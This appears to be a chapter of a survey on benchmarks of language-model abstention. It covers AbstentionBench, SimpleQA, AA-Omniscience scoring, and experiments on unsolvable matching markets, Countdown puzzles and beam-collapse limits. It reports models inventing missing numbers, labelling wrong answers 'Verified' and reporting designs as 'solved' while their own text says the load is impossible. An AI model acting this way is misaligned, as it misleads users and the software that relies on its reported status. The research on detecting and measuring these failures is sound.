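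## Benchmarks of abstention

Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain by choosing option 5. Users rarely offer such an option, so a model usually has to decide for itself whether to answer. Benchmarks of abstention test this decision with two types of question. Some questions can't be answered from the information given, such as a word problem with a missing number. Others have an established answer that the model never learned, such as the year a minor composer died. A careful reader can spot the missing number, but can't tell from the question about the composer whether the model has learned the answer.

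### Six reasons not to answer

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built AbstentionBench mainly from unanswerable questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones that a model should not decline. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups, and the table gives an invented example of each.

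| Group | Example | Why a direct answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many people have dreamed about the sea? | Nobody knows |
| False premise | When did Napoleon win the Battle of Waterloo? | He lost it |
| Stale | Who is the world chess champion? | The title may have changed hands since the model's training |
| Subjective | Is it better to live in a city or a village? | It depends on the person |
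| Underspecified context | Tickets cost $8 each. What did the family pay? | The text doesn't give the number of tickets |
| Underspecified intent | When does the match start? | The user didn't say which match |

Stale questions differ from the rest because someone with current information could answer them. They test whether a model takes into account that its information may be out of date.

To make the three new datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a shopkeeper's stock might then consist only of "How many apples are left?" The missing context is easy to notice, so these questions should be easier to decline than a problem with only one number missing.

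A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given each question and response and classifies whether the response abstains. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misclassified abstentions and other responses at the same rate, models would look more alike than they are. A model that abstained on 90% of the unanswerable questions would appear to abstain on 80%, and one that abstained on 10% would appear to abstain on 20%.

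Judging mistakes that depend on a model's writing style would be more serious, because they could create apparent differences between models that don't exist. The human-labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the judge's accuracy may differ on reasoning models' answers. A yes-or-no label also doesn't fit some good replies well. For example, a model might respond to the question about the dog's prednisone by saying that the dose is 50 mg if the dog weighs 10 kg. This is helpful and true, but it is neither clearly an answer nor clearly an abstention.

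### Larger models and reasoning models

The models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or earlier. Their recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained) ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model was best on every dataset.

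Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the version with 8 billion. This may be because larger models mainly store more facts, and detecting that a problem lacks a number requires no extra facts. Higher accuracy didn't reliably go with better abstention either. More accurate models abstained better on the mathematics problems with deleted text, but they abstained less on questions about recent events.

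Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at how each stage of training affects abstention, using Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after every stage. Training on example responses and then on human preferences improved recall for most groups of questions, but training on example responses sharply reduced it for questions with underspecified context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall. This fits the argument that grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

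The best-known result concerns reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them:

- DeepSeek-R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B
- s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B

The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most with answerable problems. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Expressions of uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

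This comparison is well designed because the models in each pair share a base model, but it includes only two pairs. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, not through reinforcement learning of their own. For OpenAI's o1, more reasoning had mixed effects. The results show that reasoning training can harm abstention, and the Tülu experiment makes it plausible that reinforcement learning does too, but neither proves that such training always causes harm.

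Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt (an instruction that the developer places before the user's question) that described when a model should not answer. It improved recall in both types of model without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. The researchers doubt that such a prompt fixes what they call models' "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". That phrase seems too strong, because a prompt can't supply an ability that the model lacks. The improvement suggests that models can recognise many of these questions but don't look for the problem, or don't act on it, unless told to.

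A model's abstentions may also be less precise in ordinary use than on a benchmark if unanswerable questions are rarer there. For example, if a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, a test with 1,000 questions of each type produces 600 warranted abstentions and 50 unwarranted ones, for a precision of 92%. If only one question in 20 is unanswerable in ordinary use, 2,000 questions produce 60 warranted abstentions and 95 unwarranted ones. Precision falls to 39%, and most of the model's abstentions are on questions that could have been answered.

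### An invented shipping charge

When a model fails to abstain on a word problem, its arithmetic can still be correct. For example, a problem might say that a shop sells an appliance for $99.99 and that a television advertisement offers it for three payments of $29.98 plus a one-time charge for shipping and handling, then ask how many cents a buyer saves by ordering from the advertisement. The problem can't be answered because it doesn't give the shipping and handling charge, but a model that ignores the charge can correctly subtract $89.94 from $99.99 and answer 1,005 cents.

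The problem doesn't give the shipping charge. In an example that Liu and colleagues print, a reasoning model assumed a charge of $9.99 and gave the answer 6. A shop price of $99.99 reproduces that answer:

| Calculation | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|
| 3 × $29.98 = $89.94 | the problem |
| Shipping and handling = $9.99 | the model's invention |
| $89.94 + $9.99 = $99.93 | the problem and the invention |
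| $99.99 − $99.93 = $0.06 | the problem and the invention |

For a charge of $c$ dollars, the saving is $10.05 - c$. The buyer would save $5.06 if the charge were $4.99 but pay $2.94 more if it were $12.99, so we can't tell from the problem which offer is cheaper. A good reply would be this formula or a question about the charge.

The model executed the procedure correctly on an input that it had partly made up, so a program that checked only the calculations would find no mistake. The invented number looks like any other number in the working, and the user sees only a plausible answer of 6 cents.

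### Whether models notice the gap

Liu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 unanswerable competition problems from a dataset called SUM. The dataset's creators had removed or blurred key information, added unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, or deleted the question itself. Liu and colleagues call it a "hallucinated answer" when a model invents the missing information, and "cognitive fixation" when it reasons until it runs out of tokens.

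The researchers tested whether the models had recognised the problem by interrupting their reasoning at many points and asking for an immediate answer. They interrupted at the word "wait" in cases of cognitive fixation and at blank lines in cases of hallucinated answers. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. It also did so in a notable share of the hallucination cases, and more often in the larger models.

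Since a model might output "I don't know" by chance, Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each point to explain why the question was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct. However, this request reveals that the question is flawed, so a model that explains the flaw correctly may have found it only after being asked. Repeated interruptions also give the model many chances to succeed.

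For the second method, which needed no leading question, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using a model's internal activations. The probe's predictions, averaged over all the reasoning so far, became more accurate as the reasoning continued. By the end, they were right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The activations therefore contain information about answerability. But once a model has written that the problem lacks a number, its activations probably reflect that sentence, so the probe may partly be detecting what the model has already written.

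In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, models that went on to fail said "I don't know" less often when interrupted, and with lower confidence, than models that went on to abstain. They seem to have detected signs that the questions were unanswerable, but too weakly to change their answers. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, that the models know and answer anyway.

Liu and colleagues then used the internal signal in a system that monitors the model's activations during reasoning and prompts it to abstain when they indicate an unanswerable problem. The table shows the results on SUM, in percent.

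| Model | Abstained | Abstained, with intervention | Right on answerable problems | Right, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 | 74 | 70 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37 | 74 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 75 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 | 78 | 67 | 65 |

The intervention lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most about 2.5 percentage points. This is better evidence that the signal is usable than the interruptions are, because pushing models to abstain indiscriminately would have lost many right answers.

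In the first column of results, four of the five models abstained on fewer than half of the problems, even though the prompt told them all not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Without these instructions they would probably have abstained even less, so results from prompts that invite abstention tend to overstate how often a model abstains when users simply ask their question. The larger model of each family did better here, unlike in AbstentionBench. The instructions may partly explain this, since a model has to follow them as well as notice that information is missing.

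### Three outcomes for a question of fact

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. A language model grades each response against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI published a comparison in September 2025 that shows why the third label matters. The first three rows below give OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

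| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Right, of those attempted | 24% | 46% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

The o4-mini model scored slightly higher on accuracy, but it was wrong nearly three times as often because it answered almost every question. Per 100 questions, it gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. A user should prefer o4-mini only if they consider the harm of a wrong answer to be less than about 4% of the benefit of a right one.

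SimpleQA's combined measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, this is

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

Another attempt with probability $q$ of being right raises the expected score if $\frac{C+q}{N+A+1} > \frac{C}{N+A}$, which simplifies to $q > F/2$. The small GPT-5 model has an F-score of about 30%, so any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right would raise its expected score. The F-score sensibly ranks this model above o4-mini, which gets 24%, but it still encourages a good deal of guessing.

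Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers, for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A language model wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining earns zero. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. By the threshold formula for penalties, a model maximises this score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

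### What the hallucination rate divides by

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out the questions that the model got right. A rate of 88% means that, of the questions the model did not get right, it answered 88% wrongly. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that definition, its figures for Gemini 3 Pro, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, would add up to more than 100%. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting this from 54% gives roughly the model's published score of 13.

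Version 1.1 came out in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower setting), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

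If partial answers score zero, we can calculate the other outcomes for the two most interesting models from the published figures. The results are approximate because those figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5% | 4.5% | 37% | 11% |

This repeats the pattern of o4-mini and the small GPT-5 model at a much higher level. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives wrong answers about five times as often. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

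Press reports have confused these measures. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's hallucination rate is lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon's rate as 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis' own page lists it as 11%. The 4.2% figure probably belongs to Argon.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model can reach a rate of zero by declining every question. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate on the original version of the benchmark, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters. Argon's rate is also very low, but its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

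A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it answers more questions correctly, because the denominator counts only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned enough to answer one more question in 100 correctly instead of declining it. It would still give 22 wrong answers, but out of 31 failures instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall intelligence index, and the share of failures that are not hallucinations a weight of 5%. By this calculation, the extra right answer would slightly lower Fable 5.1's index. Wrong answers as a share of all questions would be a simpler figure to publish alongside the rate.

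The rate also includes the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, which a model would make even if it abstained whenever its confidence was low.

### Whether newer models abstain better

On factual questions, newer models clearly do better overall. The best score in the original AA-Omniscience paper was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original version. There is little sign that models benefit from having learned the published questions. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions for 86 models on version 1.1, and scores averaged only 0.2 points higher on the private ones.

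A model can score higher by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less. The table shows the most accurate model at each of three dates on the original version. The score for GPT-5.5 and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 are calculated from the other figures.

| Date | Most accurate model | Right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13 |
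| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 43 |

If Fable 5.1 had kept Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88%, it would still have scored about 38. So roughly 25 of the 30 points gained came from knowing more answers, and about five came from declining more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* similarly reports that GPT-5.5 improved on its predecessor mostly through better recall of facts.

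The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The last figure comes from version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the comparison isn't exact. But a fall this large can hardly be due to the choice of questions. Abstention therefore contributes much more to Carbon's high score than to Fable 5.1's. Earlier, in March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had set a record low of 22%, although The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* notes that it was well behind the leading models in general ability. According to Artificial Analysis, a later version had reached 17% by April.

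A long conversation leaves more room for error than a short question. The model has to decide claim by claim what to leave out, which a benchmark with one-line answers doesn't test. HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports an average hallucination rate of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases, or 30% with web search. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

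There is much less evidence of improvement on unanswerable questions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 abstained more often than the older distilled models, but they tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and the models in AbstentionBench are older still. A model such as Carbon, which has evidently learned to decline questions about facts it lacks, may still make up a missing shipping charge, because it would have to detect that the problem itself is incomplete.

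## Experiments that test solving and abstaining together

A model that fails to abstain may be unable to work out that a problem has no answer, or it may have worked this out and answered anyway. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 help separate these cases by varying both how much work a problem takes and whether it has a valid answer. They include unsolvable problems on purpose, unlike Apple's River Crossing test, which included them by mistake.

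Three explanations could link poor execution with missing abstention:

- A single general weakness causes both failures, for example a poor sense of what the model has and has not established.
- Failed execution spoils the check for solvability. Showing that a problem has no solution often takes a procedure of its own, and models make mistakes in that procedure too.
- Models have a habit of answering that does not depend on their skill, perhaps because training has rewarded answers.

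These explanations lead to different predictions. If a single weakness causes both failures, a remedy for one should also help with the other. If models miss unsolvable problems because they make errors in executing the procedure, they should detect those problems much better when a computer runs it. If models fail to abstain out of habit, changes in wording or scoring should change how often they abstain, even when their skill stays the same.

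### Markets that have no stable matching

In a 2026 study, Hosseini and colleagues used the problem of matching applicants with employers, but allowed ties in the rankings. Suppose applicants A and B both prefer employer X to employer Y, and X is indifferent between them. Whichever applicant X hires, the other would rather work for X, and X would lose nothing by switching. Whether either matching is stable depends on the definition of a blocking pair.

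| Notion | A pair blocks the matching if | Stable matchings in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stability | both would gain by switching to each other | both |
| Strong stability | one would gain and the other would not lose | none |
| Super stability | neither would lose | none |

A weakly stable matching always exists, but a strongly stable or super-stable one may not. The study also includes a housing market in which each agent owns a house and can trade it. An allocation is in the strict core if no group could trade its own houses so that someone in the group gains and nobody in it loses. Ties can leave the strict core empty. Efficient algorithms exist for all three notions, so an ordinary program can solve these problems easily.

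For each notion, Hosseini and colleagues generated 30 markets that had a solution and 30 that did not, first with 10 agents on each side and then with 30. The prompt defined the notion and told the model to return an empty answer if no solution existed. The table shows the results for super stability, in percent.

| Model | Agents per side | Solvable: found a solution | Solvable: gave no valid matching | Unsolvable: returned the empty answer |
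|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 87 | 3 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 93 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 3 | 80 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 0 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 23 | 60 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 43 | 53 |

GPT-5.2 could tell solvable markets from unsolvable ones with 10 agents on each side, but with 30 it gave much the same reply to both. Most of its invalid replies to solvable markets were probably empty answers. If all of them were, and half the markets were solvable, an empty answer would be right only 51% of the time.

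GPT-5.2's results on the solvable markets show that it had mostly stopped distinguishing solvable from unsolvable markets as the markets grew. Its score on the unsolvable markets alone rose from 67% to 97%. An appendix to the study interprets this rise as an improvement, and suggests that larger markets contain more constraints that make an impossibility easier to spot. It also reports that all 49 of GPT-5.2's claims of impossibility in these markets were correct, but they couldn't have been wrong because every market in the group is unsolvable.

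### What the "no solution" option changes

Hosseini and colleagues also ran the same markets without telling the models that they could return an empty answer. GPT-5.2 then never claimed that a market had no solution in 180 attempts at unsolvable markets. With the option, it did so in 109 of 180. The ability to argue for impossibility was there, but the model used it only when the prompt mentioned the possibility. (The study's main table credits GPT-5.2 with up to 83% on unsolvable markets without the option, because the scoring there counts any reply that is not a valid matching as a success, unless the model timed out.)

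The option often led models to abstain on solvable markets. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for strongly stable matchings with 10 agents on each side, it solved 90% of the solvable markets without the option but identified none of the unsolvable ones. With the option, it got 70% of each right. But on the strict-core task with 10 agents, the option raised GPT-5.2's success on solvable markets from 77% to 100%, and the model also identified 80% of the unsolvable ones.

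With 30 agents, GPT-5.2 never claimed that the strict core was empty, although it solved only 10% of the solvable markets. On strong stability, it solved 23% of the solvable markets and returned the empty answer for 57% of the unsolvable ones. Hosseini and colleagues think that models declare a problem unsolvable when it seems difficult. This doesn't fit GPT-5.2's results well, since the strict core was harder for it, judging by its success rates. The textbook methods may explain more. The usual method for trading houses always produces an allocation, so a model that follows it has one to return, whereas the standard algorithm for super stability deletes options from each agent's list and reports that no solution exists if a list becomes empty.

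### Choosing a matching and repairing one

Models that cannot construct a matching might still recognise a good one, so Hosseini and colleagues gave them a list of finished candidates, sometimes with "none of the above" as an extra option. No model chose "none of the above" when a candidate met the definition. When no candidate did, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, gpt-oss-120b 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. Most wrong choices met a weaker definition than the one requested, such as weak instead of strong stability.

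Models therefore abstained too little when choosing a matching from a list but often too much when constructing one. Each task probably makes a different wrong reply easy. A listed matching that meets the weaker notion looks nearly right, whereas a model constructing a super-stable matching may fail to find one and so abstain. A general reluctance to abstain can't explain both results.

The researchers also told gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 which pairs or groups blocked their answers, and allowed two more attempts. This helped considerably in the housing markets but hardly at all in the matching markets. Hosseini and colleagues explain that when a model returns an empty answer, there is nothing for the feedback to correct. This explanation is incomplete, because when an empty answer was wrong, the researchers also told the model that a valid solution existed. The models still didn't find one,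 so they were unable to solve the problem as well as too quick to abstain.

### Code helps in markets but not with missing information

The strongest test of the spoiled check is to have a computer carry out the steps. The table compares GPT-5.2's success rates with and without code execution. The success rates with code come from only 10 markets each.

| Task | Size | Solvable, in text | Unsolvable, in text | Solvable, with code | Unsolvable, with code |
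|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 10 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict core | 30 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Strict core | 50 | | | 100% | 30% |
| Super stability | 10 | 87% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Super stability | 30 | 0% | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Super stability | 50 | | | 0% | 10% |

With 30 agents, using code restored GPT-5.2's ability to tell solvable and unsolvable markets apart, as we would expect if it had been failing to carry out the steps correctly. Its choice of methods was not especially good, though. For 10 agents, its programs could fall back on trying every possible matching, of which there are about 3.6 million. That is infeasible for 30 agents, where GPT-5.2 used either a search that rules out options as it goes or a standard method repeated with random tie-breaking. For 50 agents, it tried the proper algorithm for super stability but left out a step, and most of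 its runs on unsolvable markets failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had a different problem. With 30 agents on each side, they tried many random ways of breaking ties and, if none worked, reported that no super-stable matching existed. They correctly reported this for all 10 unsolvable markets but solved only 30% of the solvable ones. A failed random search doesn't prove that no such matching exists, so reporting infeasibility on that basis is another form of the confusion between beyond-capacity and infeasible instances.

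Code made no such difference on underdetermined questions. Suppose someone ranks four fruits in the order apple, pear, plum, fig, and a model has to say whether they prefer an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum. The ranking doesn't settle this, because the first pair contains both the best fruit and the worst. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained a single item and the other bundle contained about 20. With complete rankings of 50 items, GPT-5.2 correctly declined to decide in 17% of such cases, and the others never did. When one bundle was at least as good as the other item by item, every model always answered correctly.

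When the models could write code for these comparisons, they were always wrong. They wrote their unstated assumption into the program as a rule, and the interpreter applied it correctly without detecting that the input was missing information. For questions whose answers did follow from the rankings, code removed all the errors caused by longer lists.

Prompts affected these questions more. Hosseini and colleagues tried several kinds of hint on the bundle comparisons. Each cell gives the percentage of determined questions answered correctly, then the percentage of underdetermined ones.

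| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Multiple choice with "not enough information" | 97 / 0 | 83 / 37 |
| General warning not to assume an answer | 43 / 80 | 73 / 63 |
| Warning about this type of comparison | 73 / 27 | 27 / 93 |
| Worked examples that end in abstention | 93 / 10 | 97 / 83 |

Worked examples helped gpt-oss-120b a great deal, but mainly on the type of question they showed. It still scored 0% on questions about an item missing from the ranking when the examples were about bundles, but reached 83% when the examples were about missing items.

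Hosseini and colleagues conclude from these results that the two kinds of abstention failure respond to different remedies. Code helps with unsolvable markets and prompting helps with underdetermined questions, but neither helps with the other problem. This is evidence against a single weakness behind both failures. The evidence about code is strong, but the evidence about prompting is weaker because the general warning made GPT-5.2 lose more than half of its right answers on determined questions. Similarly, the "no solution" option made models give up on solvable markets. In both settings, prompts mainly changed how readily the models abstained.

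### Countdown puzzles and false checks

Some of the markets had no solution, whereas Guan and colleagues studied puzzles that have solutions but may be beyond a model's capacity. In Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. The puzzles used three to eight numbers, and they get harder as numbers are added. The researchers tested five open models, from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without an instruction to admit when they could not solve a puzzle.

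Without the instruction, only DeepSeek-V3.2 declined at all, in fewer than 1% of cases. (A later table in the same paper gives Qwen3-8B a refusal rate of 13.9%, perhaps because the prompt was different.) Qwen3-8B's error rate rose above 65% with eight numbers. With the instruction, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 declined more often, but gpt-oss-120b still did not. On the hardest puzzles, more than 80% of the hopeless attempts continued.

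Guan and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B more closely. In 20% of all cases, it answered a puzzle beyond its capacity, meaning one it got right in at most half of its attempts. In 3.4%, it declined a puzzle within its capacity. They call this a sixfold bias towards overconfidence, but the ratio also depends on the mix of puzzles, since a test with more hard puzzles gives a model more chances to be overconfident. Some of the answers in the 20% may have been right, because a puzzle that the model solves 40% of the time still counts as beyond its capacity.

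Among the hardest puzzles, Qwen3-32B declined about 30% of those beyond its capacity and about 10% of those within it. Its abstentions therefore gave some indication of which puzzles it could not solve, but far too little to protect a user from wrong answers.

Most failures were what Guan and colleagues call specious reasoning, a derivation that looks valid but contains a mistake. These made up 57% to 68% of failures, depending on difficulty. Most of the rest were attempts that continued without reaching an answer. In one specious example, a model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6, using each number exactly once. It answered

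$$(67 - (8 \times 6 + 12/6)) + ((74 - 74) \times (88 - 10))$$

The expression does equal 17, but it uses the 6 twice. The model checked this condition more than once. Each time, it listed the eight numbers with a single 6 and concluded that it had used all of them exactly once. The puzzle does have a solution, and the model's own trick of multiplying unwanted numbers by zero leads to one:

$$88 - 67 - 12 + 8 + (74 - 74) \times (10 - 6) = 17$$

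"No solution exists" would therefore have been false. The example also shows how an execution error can prevent abstention. The model checked its answer for a reason to reject it, but found none because it miscounted the numbers.

Other failures occurred even though the model checked its answer correctly. In another Countdown example, a model wrote an expression under the heading "Final Correct Expression (Verified)", then noted that the result was still not the target and kept offering answers. Qwen3-32B's answers to puzzles beyond its capacity used two to three times as many tokens as proper refusals, so length gave some warning of such failures. But length alone is not a reliable sign, since a hard puzzle can also take longer to solve correctly.

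### Detecting unsolvable puzzles and problems

Peng and colleagues tested whether models could solve problems and detect unsolvable ones across several kinds of task. In the 24 game, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every node exactly once and returns to the start. Hitori is a puzzle in which the player shades squares to remove repeated numbers. Programs confirmed which instances of these puzzles were unsolvable. For competition mathematics, a language model rewrote solvable problems to contain a contradiction, and the researchers checked the test problems by hand. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of solvable problems solved, followed by the percentage of unsolvable problems detected.

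| Task | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low reasoning | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 game | 94 / 94 | 98 / 78 | 14 / 50 | 81 / 17 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 100 / 98 | 84 / 94 | 8 / 82 | 38 / 57 |
| Hitori | 98 / 100 | 70 / 86 | 6 / 12 | 35 / 7 |
| Competition mathematics | 95 / 21 | 85 / 40 | 62 / 43 | 68 / 15 |

On the puzzles, Gemini 3 did very well at both solving and detecting impossible cases. This fits the idea that detection depends on execution, since a model has to rule out every possible route or combination to show that none works. But the weaker models don't follow a consistent pattern. Qwen3-4B solved 81% of the Game of 24 puzzles but detected only 17% of the impossible ones, while GPT-5.1 found few Hamiltonian cycles but called most of the impossible graphs unsolvable. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the easy mazes but detected 86% of the blocked ones.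 It may have called most mazes unsolvable, but the table doesn't show how often it did so for mazes that could be solved.

Gemini 3, the best solver, had its largest gap between solving and abstaining in competition mathematics, where it solved 95% of the normal problems but detected only 21% of the contradictions. A model can solve a mathematics problem without checking that all its conditions are consistent, so it may reach an answer without encountering the contradiction. Some of the contradictions may also be subtle, since the researchers kept problems whose flaw DeepSeek-R1 had missed, provided that it agreed the problem was unsolvable after they explained the flaw.

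### Designs beyond a limit the model can calculate

A model that misses a contradiction in a request may be answering out of habit, or it may not have noticed the problem. To distinguish these explanations, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, separately measured whether models could calculate the limit that made a request impossible. The limits were the load at which a steel beam collapses and the speed at which a spinning disk bursts. Two independent solvers computed each limit, and the researchers then set the requested load or speed a known percentage above or below it.

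The beam questions asked for four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated load, but the fourth is the bending moment that remains after the beam is loaded and unloaded. This moment has no valid value if the beam has already collapsed. Each reply also had to report a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Possible beams solved | Impossible disks rejected | Limits calculated precisely enough |
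|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 8 of 10 |

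Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could solve the possible beams and calculate the collapse limits, but they either accepted or failed to answer nearly all the impossible ones. Some of the loads exceeded the limit by 10% or 30%, far more than the models' largest typical error in calculating it, 0.014%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse limit but still gave a value for the remaining moment and reported the problem as solved, so software that read only the status would miss the warning.

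The original wording of the beam questions was partly to blame, because two beam sections of different strength meet at the middle support and the text didn't say which one sets the limit there. Standard theory uses the weaker section, but if the stronger one is used, only six of the 20 impossible beams remain impossible. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one of those six, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none. When Yang and Wang stated the rule and said the data were exact, Claude Opus 5 still rejected only five of the 20. It accepted the other 15, even though it stated in 13 of those replies that the load was impossible.

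In the most revealing test, the researchers used new designs and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. When the researchers asked for a full answer to the same questions, it accepted 21 of the 40, even though they had instructed it in the prompt to decline if any quantity had no valid value. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams when asked only about feasibility. When asked for a full answer, it accepted six and gave no answer for another six.

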